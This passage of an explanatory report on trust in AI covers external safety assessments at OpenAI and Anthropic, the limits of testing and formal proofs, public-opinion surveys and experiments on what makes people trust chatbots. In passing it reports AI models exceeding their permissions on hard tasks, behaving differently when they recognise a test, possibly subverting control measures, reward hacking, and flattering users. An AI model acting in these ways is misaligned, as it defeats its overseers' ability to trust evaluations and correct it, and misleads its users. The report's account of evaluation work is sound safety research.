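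OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead describes pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praises the choice of assessors but likewise thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from that pledge.

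The nonprofit research lab Transluce published detailed terms for its work at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They can ask to see more than the agreement covers, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.

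| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, including at least one internal-only model, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | Models during training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments, without a company veto | A report under their own editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
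| What the company may remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request delays |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. The public will learn nothing from Transluce about these models, even though severe risks would first appear in them if Apollo Research is right that such risks can arise before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the management, will receive the full, unredacted findings, but patients, customers and legislators will have to trust the committee to act on them.

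Money can also compromise an assessor. Laux and colleagues worried about assessment bodies that collect fees from the developers they judge. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an assessor that needs a company's permission to return next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

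American policy now encourages such arrangements but gives little detail about how they should work. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The commitments are voluntary. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced METR's access, and said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

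A company can pledge to partner with an auditor without specifying what the auditor may see or publish, or what the company may redact. OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible even though they fall short of Altman's promise. A company could therefore keep the pledge while giving its auditor much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

### How METR corrected a risk report

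One case shows what an outside assessor can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because there is less time to find models' faults when they improve faster. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for such acceleration.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its public report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than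 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

The published figure was not exactly false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the public report left out the company's own doubt about whether the true value was above or below 2. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission, and no test of Claude would have revealed it.

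METR also made its own estimate, for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Because the estimate is so uncertain, METR's correction is more convincing about Anthropic's confidence than about the exact speed.

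Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, a much broader right than it has under the arrangement it announced in October. METR could still say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Without that evidence, readers have to decide whether to trust METR. This is easier than deciding whether to trust Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

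Even if readers could see the redacted evidence, it might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

### Proving that software cannot fail in a certain way

A mathematical proof can cover everything a program might do, while tests cover only some of it. In formal verification, someone writes down a precise property, such as "this program never reads memory it should not read", and proves that the code has it. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. The work can be extremely slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

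Nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote such a proof, because the checker would reject a faulty step from either. O'Neill's remark that people with proofs don't need trust applies here almost literally.

Formal proofs are the strongest evidence available that software deserves to be relied on, but they are very narrow. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs or show that the program calculates the right result. People also have to choose which property to prove, so this method depends on a value judgement as much as ordinary testing does.

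These proofs also concern conventional software, and do not show that a language model behaves well. A proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody can define mathematically what every melanoma looks like in a photograph. A proof might show that the mole program never sends a patient's pictures to the wrong address, but engineers would still have to test whether it recognises her melanoma.

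### From test results to real use

A model with a perfect test score can still fail. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

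The improvement is large, but a 0% failure rate in a test does not show that the model never fails. If a model failed in none of 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 trials roughly one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in 100,000 similar tasks. More trials without a failure would lower the 3% limit, but only for situations like those in the test. OpenAI designed this test with a known incident in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

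Larger samples help less if a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research lists such awareness among the limits of testing finished models, and found in earlier work with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests. Assessors want to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts partly because that reasoning may reveal that the model suspects a test. Apollo Research will examine in its pilot, among other things, whether such reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion.

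Results may also fail to carry over to a new use. A model that guesses at half of the difficult questions in the AA-Omniscience test might do much better in a product that lets it search the web, but worse with patients who describe their symptoms vaguely or write in a language the testers did not use. Testers can reduce this problem by testing the whole product with the people who will use it, but they have to repeat the tests for each use.

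Each version of a system has to be tested again, since an update can make it worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, the new model scored higher on the Intelligence Index overall. But Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A company that had approved the old model for answering such questions could not have relied on the higher overall score to approve the new one.

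## Surveys of whether people trust AI

Researchers usually measure people's trust in AI by asking them about it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They ran the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025. A team at the University of Melbourne conducted the study independently, with some funding from the consulting firm KPMG.

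The main question was "How willing are you to trust AI?", with seven possible answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Of the respondents, 46% chose a willing answer, 35% chose an unwilling one, and 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. The study's summary reports that 54% of people are wary of trusting AI, which includes the 19% in the middle. It would be equally accurate to report that 65% are not unwilling to trust it. A survey's headline figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the middle answers were counted.

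In response to a separate set of questions, 58% viewed AI systems as trustworthy, 12 points more than the share who trusted them. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk, which people take on when they trust a system but not when they judge it trustworthy. This fits the sequence psychologists use, in which perceived trustworthiness leads to trust. The question format may also have contributed to the gap, because respondents rated trustworthiness by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content.

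The 58% average also combines different levels of trust in AI's usefulness and its safety. While 65% of respondents thought AI systems could provide accurate and helpful output, only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, about half thought AI provided a helpful service, and only a third thought it was safe. Someone who thinks AI is helpful but unsafe can consistently use a chatbot every day and still not tell it about their health.

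### Trust in what?

"AI" can mean a chatbot, a face recognition system or a robot from a film, and survey respondents rarely say which they had in mind. To reduce this problem, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about one of four topics. The share willing to trust AI was 52% for AI in healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and 42% for AI in human resources. Because the assignment was random, the ten-point gap between healthcare and human resources must come mainly from what people read about the application rather than from differences between the groups.

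The descriptions respondents read may have favoured healthcare. They read that healthcare AI was used to improve the diagnosis of disease and that doctors used it to inform their decisions, while the description of human resources AI mentioned predicting which employees would quit. Respondents who trusted healthcare AI may therefore have been trusting the doctor as well, but a patient who uses the mole program at home does so without a doctor.

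People can trust an AI system and distrust the company that made it, so a question about trust in AI generally does not measure trust in a particular company. The same survey asked how much confidence respondents had in different organisations to develop and use AI in the public's interest. In advanced economies, 50% had high confidence in universities and research institutions, 30% in big technology companies, 26% in their government and 23% in commercial organisations generally. In emerging economies, 55% had high confidence in big technology companies.

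Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys in Europe and America showed even less trust in technology executives than in AI. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of "major AI companies". The question doesn't specify a task, so respondents must give a single answer even if they trust one leader to build a capable model but not to tell Congress about its faults, and trust another to do neither.

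The public trusts regulators little more than it trusts companies. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare et al., 2025) collects results from several polls. In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, though the negative wording of the statement may have raised that figure. In Britain, 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Yet in a 2022 survey covering several countries, 71% rejected the statement that AI needs no regulation. People may reasonably want AI to be regulated while doubting that the existing regulators can do it well.

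Researchers have for some time asked about trust in organisations as well as in AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018 about their trust in various actors to develop and regulate AI. Which of these a survey asks about also affects how well the answers can predict acceptance of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between trust in AI systems and acceptance of their use (where 1 would be a perfect match), and of 0.52 between confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI and acceptance. The first figure may be high partly because respondents answered both questions about the same application.

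Small changes in wording do not always affect survey answers. Dreksler and colleagues note that when Zhang and Dafoe asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, the answers hardly differed. Researchers have to test which changes matter, and few have done so. According to the same overview, most surveys of general opinion on AI lack established measures, and few of the measures they use have been tested much.

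### Five American surveys compared

A comparison of surveys from 2026 shows how much the results can depend on the question asked. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an article on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys of American adults by Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, each with between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents.

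Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which researchers choose people at random, for instance by writing to randomly selected addresses. He left out the many polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such poll, a fifth of the Americans under 30 endorsed a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a probability sample, only 3% did. Roser's criterion would exclude most research on attitudes to AI. Dreksler and colleagues report the sampling methods of 112 studies in their database. Of these, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without trying to make the sample resemble the population.

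All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the margin varied widely. In Pew's June survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

Much of the difference between the Pew and Quinnipiac results probably comes from Pew's middle option. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The two surveys' negative figures are almost the same, so it seems that most people who chose the middle answer would otherwise have given a positive one. Gallup's survey supports this, since it also had a middle option and also found 9% positive. However, Pew and Quinnipiac asked different things, and somebody can expect AI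 to do more good than harm without feeling excited about it. To measure the effect of the middle option alone, researchers would have to ask one sample the same question and offer the option to a random half.

The middle answer is hard to interpret. It might come from someone who has weighed AI's benefits and risks and found them equal, or from someone who has never thought about AI and wants to finish the survey. Leaving it out of a report can also mislead readers. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Reporting only the first two figures would correctly show twice as many pessimists as optimists, but it would omit the largest group.

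Trends are similarly hard to interpret. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The answer options have stayed the same, but the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. If Pew had used that wording in 2026, people might well have thought of something less alarming than what they now call AI. The new wording could explain part of the change in opinion, but the change is probably too large for it to explain all of it.

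Roser's conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive about AI is well supported, because five surveys with different questions and methods agree on it. There is no single answer to how many more Americans are negative.

### Concern about AI is not distrust of it

Roser ends by advising the AI industry to take public concerns more seriously if it wants to earn trust. That is sensible advice, but the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos questions he reports are about excitement, harm and whether AI is good for society, not about trust. Concern is worry about what AI may do to oneself or others, whereas distrust is unwillingness to depend on something because one expects it to fail or do harm. A dermatologist might completely trust a program that examines moles, yet worry that young doctors will never learn to examine them without it. Someone else might never believe a chatbot because he thinks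 they produce nonsense, yet not worry about them.

In the Melbourne study, many people both worried about AI and trusted it. In Brazil, 75% of respondents felt at least moderately worried about AI, and 53% were willing to rely on it. Those figures total 128%, so at least 28% of the Brazilian respondents were both. Across all 47 countries, 61% were worried and 68% were optimistic, so at least 29% were both.

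Concern can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how well any system works. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park et al., 2026) reports that in Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 American adults, more respondents than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative expectations about its effects on the environment and schools rose sharply, mainly among young adults. A student who worries about data centres' electricity use would be just as worried if the mole program never missed another melanoma.

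In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, which seems fair. But these answers do not show how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

Trust and concern can nonetheless change together. Gillespie and colleagues put some of the same questions to people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later:

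| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| View AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

AI use rose while trust in it fell. The study suggests that people became more careful as they used AI and learned about its limits, such as its tendency to hallucinate. This is plausible, but in the same survey, people who used AI more often also trusted it more. If experience lowers trust, we might expect frequent users to trust AI less, unless the most trusting people were also the first to adopt it. The survey cannot settle this because it sampled different people each year, so it did not measure how anyone's trust changed after they started using chatbots.

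### Comparing countries

Differences between countries are much larger than changes over time. In the Melbourne study, 79% of Nigerians were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% of Finns. The average was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Polling by Ipsos shows a similar pattern. According to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, every country polled with an income per person below $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks.

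However, some countries rank differently when researchers measure trust in other ways. In one review of more than 500 studies, with participants from 62 countries, average trust ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia on a 100-point scale. The table compares some of these averages with the Melbourne results.

| Country | Willing to trust AI, Melbourne study | Average trust in the review (0–100) | Studies in the review |
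|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 70 | 50 |
| China | 68% | 70 | 121 |
| Norway | 54% | 80 | 2 |
| Spain | 51% | 47 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 42% | 63 | 27 |
| United States | 41% | 61 | 146 |
| Germany | 32% | 55 | 31 |
| Japan | 28% | 56 | 9 |
| Finland | 25% | 60 | 2 |

One column gives a percentage of people and the other an average score, so only the order of the countries can be compared. China and India are near the top of both. Spain is last in the review but has one of the highest levels of trust among advanced economies in the Melbourne study. Finland is last in one column and in the middle of the other. Norway's 80 is weak evidence of high trust, because the review had only two studies from there.

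The studies in the review also covered different subjects in different countries. Fourteen of the studies from India concerned shopping and three concerned healthcare, while five of those from the United States concerned shopping and 24 concerned healthcare. Some of the apparent difference between Indians and Americans may therefore reflect whether they were asked about shopping or healthcare.

Surveys can disagree about which of two countries trusts AI more, as they do for Japan and Britain. In the Melbourne study, 42% of Britons and 28% of Japanese were willing to trust AI. But *Beyond the machine*, which used online surveys from November 2024, found that Japanese respondents trusted AI considerably more than British respondents. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), the Japanese average was 3.41 and the British average was 2.48.

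Response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question, could produce such a reversal. Suppose everyone in one country chooses 4 out of 7, while in another half choose 6 and half choose 1. The first country has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if researchers count only answers above the midpoint, as the Melbourne study does, the first country scores 0% and the second 50%. The midpoint also meant different things in the two surveys. A 4 on a scale from "not at all" to "completely" suggests moderate trust, while the middle answer in the Melbourne study was "neither willing nor unwilling".

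This is probably not the whole explanation, since the answers in *Beyond the machine* were spread almost as widely in Japan as in Britain. The two surveys also used different panels and different words. But there are other signs that response style matters. For its chapter of the 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares how many people in over 30 countries agreed with eight statements. Japan had some of the lowest agreement rates throughout, although the statements covered nervousness about AI as well as trust and excitement. If the Japanese simply disliked AI, they should have agreed more often that it made them nervous. (They did report plenty of worry in the Melbourne study, which asked them how strongly they felt it, without a statement to agree with.)

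The other main possible explanation is sampling. The Melbourne study matched its samples to each country's population by age, gender and region, but not by education, and half of its respondents had been to university. Among graduates, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of other respondents. Suppose these figures held in a country where 10% of adults are graduates, but 70% of those who answered the survey were. The true level of trust would be 40%, but the survey would report 48%. Online panels are likely to exaggerate trust most in poorer countries, where fewer people have degrees or spend much time online. Correcting for this could narrow the gap between emerging and advanced economies, but no plausible correction would account for the whole difference between Nigeria (79%) and Finland (25%).

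*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) combines the Melbourne results with official European Union statistics, which provide a rough check on the survey panels. The official statistics show that the two countries differ sharply in their use of generative AI, but in the Melbourne panels, 57% of Danes and 62% of Romanians used AI tools at least every few months. The official figures cover a narrower category of AI, so the two sources need not agree exactly. Still, the Romanians who joined the panel may have been unusually comfortable with technology. If they were, that may partly explain why levels of trust were similar in the two countries, at 41% in Denmark and 45% in Romania.

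The World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs and values, recently added a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The question does not measure trust in AI or willingness to use it. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed the responses of 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Of those who chose "good" or "bad", 57% chose "good". Another 4,730 people had never heard of AI, and almost 2,000 said they did not know. As a share of the whole sample, 47% chose "good".

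Translation adds to the uncertainty. The data show no respondents in Morocco or Singapore who had never heard of AI. A missing or differently worded answer option is a more likely explanation than every Moroccan in the sample having heard of it.

A general belief that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable answer, and it ranked among the leading predictors in every country. In the Melbourne study, trust in AI was instead most strongly associated with confidence in the institutions that use it and the laws that govern it. The two studies asked about different attitudes, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Melbourne result is also a little circular, because anyone who believes that current laws make AI safe already largely trusts it. Neither study shows what causes trust, although Gillespie and colleagues call their predictors "drivers".

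### What governments can learn from the answers

None of these percentages measures how much trust AI deserves. Nigerians and Finns answered largely about the same products from the same few companies. Those products may work somewhat better in one language than in another, but that could hardly justify a threefold difference in trust. In the same survey, over half of the employees who used AI said they had made mistakes in their work because of it, which hints that some trust is misplaced. But researchers would have to compare those mistakes with the work AI did well to know whether employees had trusted it too much.

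Experts' opinions do not settle whether AI deserves trust either. According to the AI Index chapter, 84% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it, and patients may know more about what it is like to be treated with it.

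Surveys are much better evidence of whether people accept how their government handles AI, which matters for legitimacy. In the Melbourne study, 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. People in EU countries were no more satisfied with the rules than people in other advanced economies. The survey ended before the AI Act's first obligations applied in February 2025, so this result does not yet show that the Act has failed to reassure people. Researchers could test whether people notice such a law by repeating the survey once the postponed duties for high-risk systems are in force.

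People who view AI favourably in a survey may or may not trust their government. Flanders and Nungsari point out that people may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it, or because they think officials are corrupt and hope a machine would be fairer. The World Values Survey cannot separate these groups because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone. A minister who read a favourable result as approval of human officials supervising AI could be badly wrong about the second group.

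Surveys also give politicians some warning of public pressure over AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, so neither party can dismiss the concern as the other's cause. The strength of that pressure is harder to predict. In a British survey in May 2023, 64% of adults thought automation would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% were worried about their own jobs. People may be less likely to protest about job losses if they don't expect to lose their own jobs.

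Surveys can find concerns that regulators have overlooked if they let people explain their answers. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) complain that most studies measure only how risky people think an application is, not what they fear about it. A high score could reflect fear of errors, bias or a judge without empathy, and each would need a different remedy. The researchers therefore asked 488 Germans which risks and benefits they expected from AI that gives legal advice and AI that settles disputes, and how they weighed the two. Respondents named a wide variety of risks and benefits. The AI Act classifies settling disputes as high-risk but not giving legal advice, so a company selling a legal chatbot has no duty to assess most of the risks that respondents described. The Act also does not require companies to consult the public about high-risk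 uses.

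## Experiments on what makes people trust an AI system

In the Melbourne survey, people who used AI more often also trusted it more, but the survey could not show which came first. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups that are treated differently in only one way. To find out whether confident wording makes patients trust the mole program, they could show a random half of the patients "this mole is harmless" and the other half "this mole is probably harmless", then measure trust in both groups. A large difference in trust would have to come from the wording, because chance decided who read which sentence. The experimenters would not need to know whether the mole was harmless. Many experiments on trust in AI don't check whether the system's answers are correct, so they can show what produces trust but not whether the system deserves it.

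### Ratings, games and advice

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. Everett and colleagues compare twelve rating scales, which range from three to 40 questions. The scales cover different things. One includes a question about what percentage of the time a robot will "protect people", while another includes the statement "I like using the system for decision making." A change to a system could therefore raise its score on one scale but not on another.

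Ratings of one quality can also depend on another. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), robots that recommended taking action scored 5.2 out of 7 for capability, and robots that recommended doing nothing scored 3.9, although a moral recommendation reveals little about what a robot can do. Giving a rating also involves no risk, even when a patient ticks "completely trust".

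In a trust game, a player risks money by sending it to a partner who may keep it all. An AI has no use for money and so isn't tempted to keep it, which leaves the player guessing how somebody programmed it. If the AI's share goes to a researcher or a company, she may be deciding whether to trust them instead. An advantage of playing the game with a program is that people are less likely to send it money out of generosity, as they sometimes do with a human partner. But the game is very different from most uses of AI. Patients who use a program that checks moles, for example, don't send it money and hope to get some back.

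Other researchers record whether people take a system's advice. If the advice is a number, they can calculate how far a person moves towards it:

(final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 10% chance that her mole is cancerous, the program estimates 50%, and she revises her estimate to 20%. She has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, or a quarter of the way. This doesn't necessarily mean she distrusts the program, since *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people typically moved only 20% to 30% of the way toward other people's advice.

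This measure misses people who already agreed with the advice, because they have nothing to revise. It also doesn't show why people changed their answers. Advice can remind people of something they had forgotten, and they may act on it without forming any opinion of the adviser. Recording whether people delegate a task to a system has a similar weakness, because they may delegate to save effort or avoid blame.

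### Performance trust and moral trust

People can trust a system to work well without trusting it to behave well. Psychologists use "performance trust" for confidence that a system is capable and reliable, and "moral trust" for confidence that it is ethical and sincere. A participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decision-making, made much the same distinction, calling the adviser "useful for intel" but adding, "I do not particularly trust it for advice".

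How much each kind matters depends on the system. Everett and colleagues describe research on 20 AI systems in which higher ratings of performance and of morality were both associated with higher overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps, and morality for autonomous killer drones. They also cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in automated vehicles and general algorithms better than it predicted trust in chatbots and social robots.

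This pattern makes sense because most drivers expect nothing worse from a map than a wrong turn, while an accurate drone may frighten people more than an inaccurate one. But the research on 20 systems only related one set of ratings to another, so it does not show that people would trust a drone if it seemed more moral.

Some people trust AI in moral matters because it seems to have no ulterior motives. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI that either checked whether others had followed moral rules or made moral decisions itself. Those who considered the checking role were more willing to prefer an AI, and 35% of them mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the decision-making role. This is a poor reason to trust a commercial product on moral matters, because the company that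 built it has motives even if the AI has none.

### Human-like design and confident wording

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) tested the effects of varying a chatbot's design and sociability on 2,400 people in several countries. Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher on the item "humanlike" than the least human-like one. The combined changes made the chatbot seem more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not everywhere. They did not change how people saw the abilities that matter for factual accuracy. Their effects on trust differed around the world, so designers cannot assume that a more human manner will raise trust.

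Wording is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing the content. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned each AI explanation a hedged tone (with words such as "might" and "possibly"), a neutral tone ("likely") or a confident tone ("definitely" or "without doubt"), regardless of whether the explanation contained an error. Earlier work it cites found that hedging lowers trust and that a confident tone raises it, even when the answer is wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that references can also increase trust, even when they give an answer little support.

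*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) summarises recent experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could increase trust. These results may be compatible with findings that hedging reduces trust. The word "probably" makes a system sound weaker in a single answer, but over many answers people may learn that the system uses it when it is more likely to be wrong, and come to value its unhedged answers.

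### Flattering answers

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned half of the participants to a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the other half to one that treated it as unjustified.

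People who talked to the flattering version gave it 8% higher ratings for performance trust and 9% higher for moral trust, a difference of a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They felt more in the right about the conflict and were less willing to apologise or make amends. An experiment with 804 people who read invented conflicts gave similar results.

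However, these experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, which the researchers instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may well trust a chatbot less after it has criticized them, so the difference in trust could come from flattery raising it, criticism lowering it, or both.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps separate these possibilities because it included an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants either discussed policies such as a four-day working week or received feedback on their emails. They rated the ordinary chatbot as more trustworthy than one that put accuracy before agreement. The two flattering versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one in trustworthiness.

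So disagreement may lower trust more than extra flattery raises it. But the ordinary chatbot already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time in one test, which left less room for extra flattery to have an effect. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect a small effect. The result still gives some reason to doubt that users will reward accuracy. In a separate test where users pressed the chatbots to accept wrong answers, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%.

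Agreement seems to raise trust most when it does not sound like flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, a chatbot that adapted its opinions to users' opinions gained trust if its tone was neutral but lost trust if it also complimented them, because it seemed less authentic. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with their invented conflicts. Taking the user's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the chatbot wrote in a machine-like style, but their figures imply almost no effect when it wrote like a close friend. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many probably did not notice the flattery.

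### Mistakes people have seen

Older research reviewed by Everett and colleagues found that trust in an algorithm drops quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks that look easy. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people also stop following the algorithm's advice.

Researchers asked 490 people in Britain to each judge an everyday dilemma. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 for it online. Participants then asked an AI adviser their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give either useful or useless advice. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share of a project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then returned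 to the original dilemma, and the adviser made a sensible-sounding case for either the generous option or the selfish one.

The table shows how participants rated the adviser before returning to the dilemma, and how far their judgements then moved on a 100-point scale. The movements are calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Adviser had been useful | Adviser had been absurd |
|---|---|---|
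| Rating of its advice (−50 to 50) | 38 | −33 |
| Movement after generous advice | 6 points towards generosity | 11 points towards generosity |
| Movement after selfish advice | 18 points towards selfishness | 18 points towards selfishness |

The absurd answers badly damaged the adviser's reputation. Even at the end, the quality of its earlier answers accounted for about 22% of the variation in how trustworthy people rated it, excluding variation due to the final advice. But people who had read about the potted plants followed the final advice about as much as people who had not.

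This is consistent with the older findings. Landes and colleagues' participants could see that the new advice looked sensible. Someone who must decide whether to use an algorithm before seeing its advice can judge it only by its record, so a bad record may matter a great deal.

### A label that says "AI"

In another experiment, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people advice written by an AI model. They told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the advice as more reliable when they were told it came from the philosopher (57.6 on a 100-point scale) than when they were told it came from ChatGPT (51.1). They also considered the philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but only when the advice was generous. Participants who read generous advice gave answers about 13 points more generous than those who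 read selfish advice, and the stated source made no detectable difference to this effect.

A larger experiment did find that a label affects people's choices. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. They compared the columnist's replies with replies from GPT-4, which they had asked to imitate his style. Their 642 participants saw the dilemmas in one of three ways:

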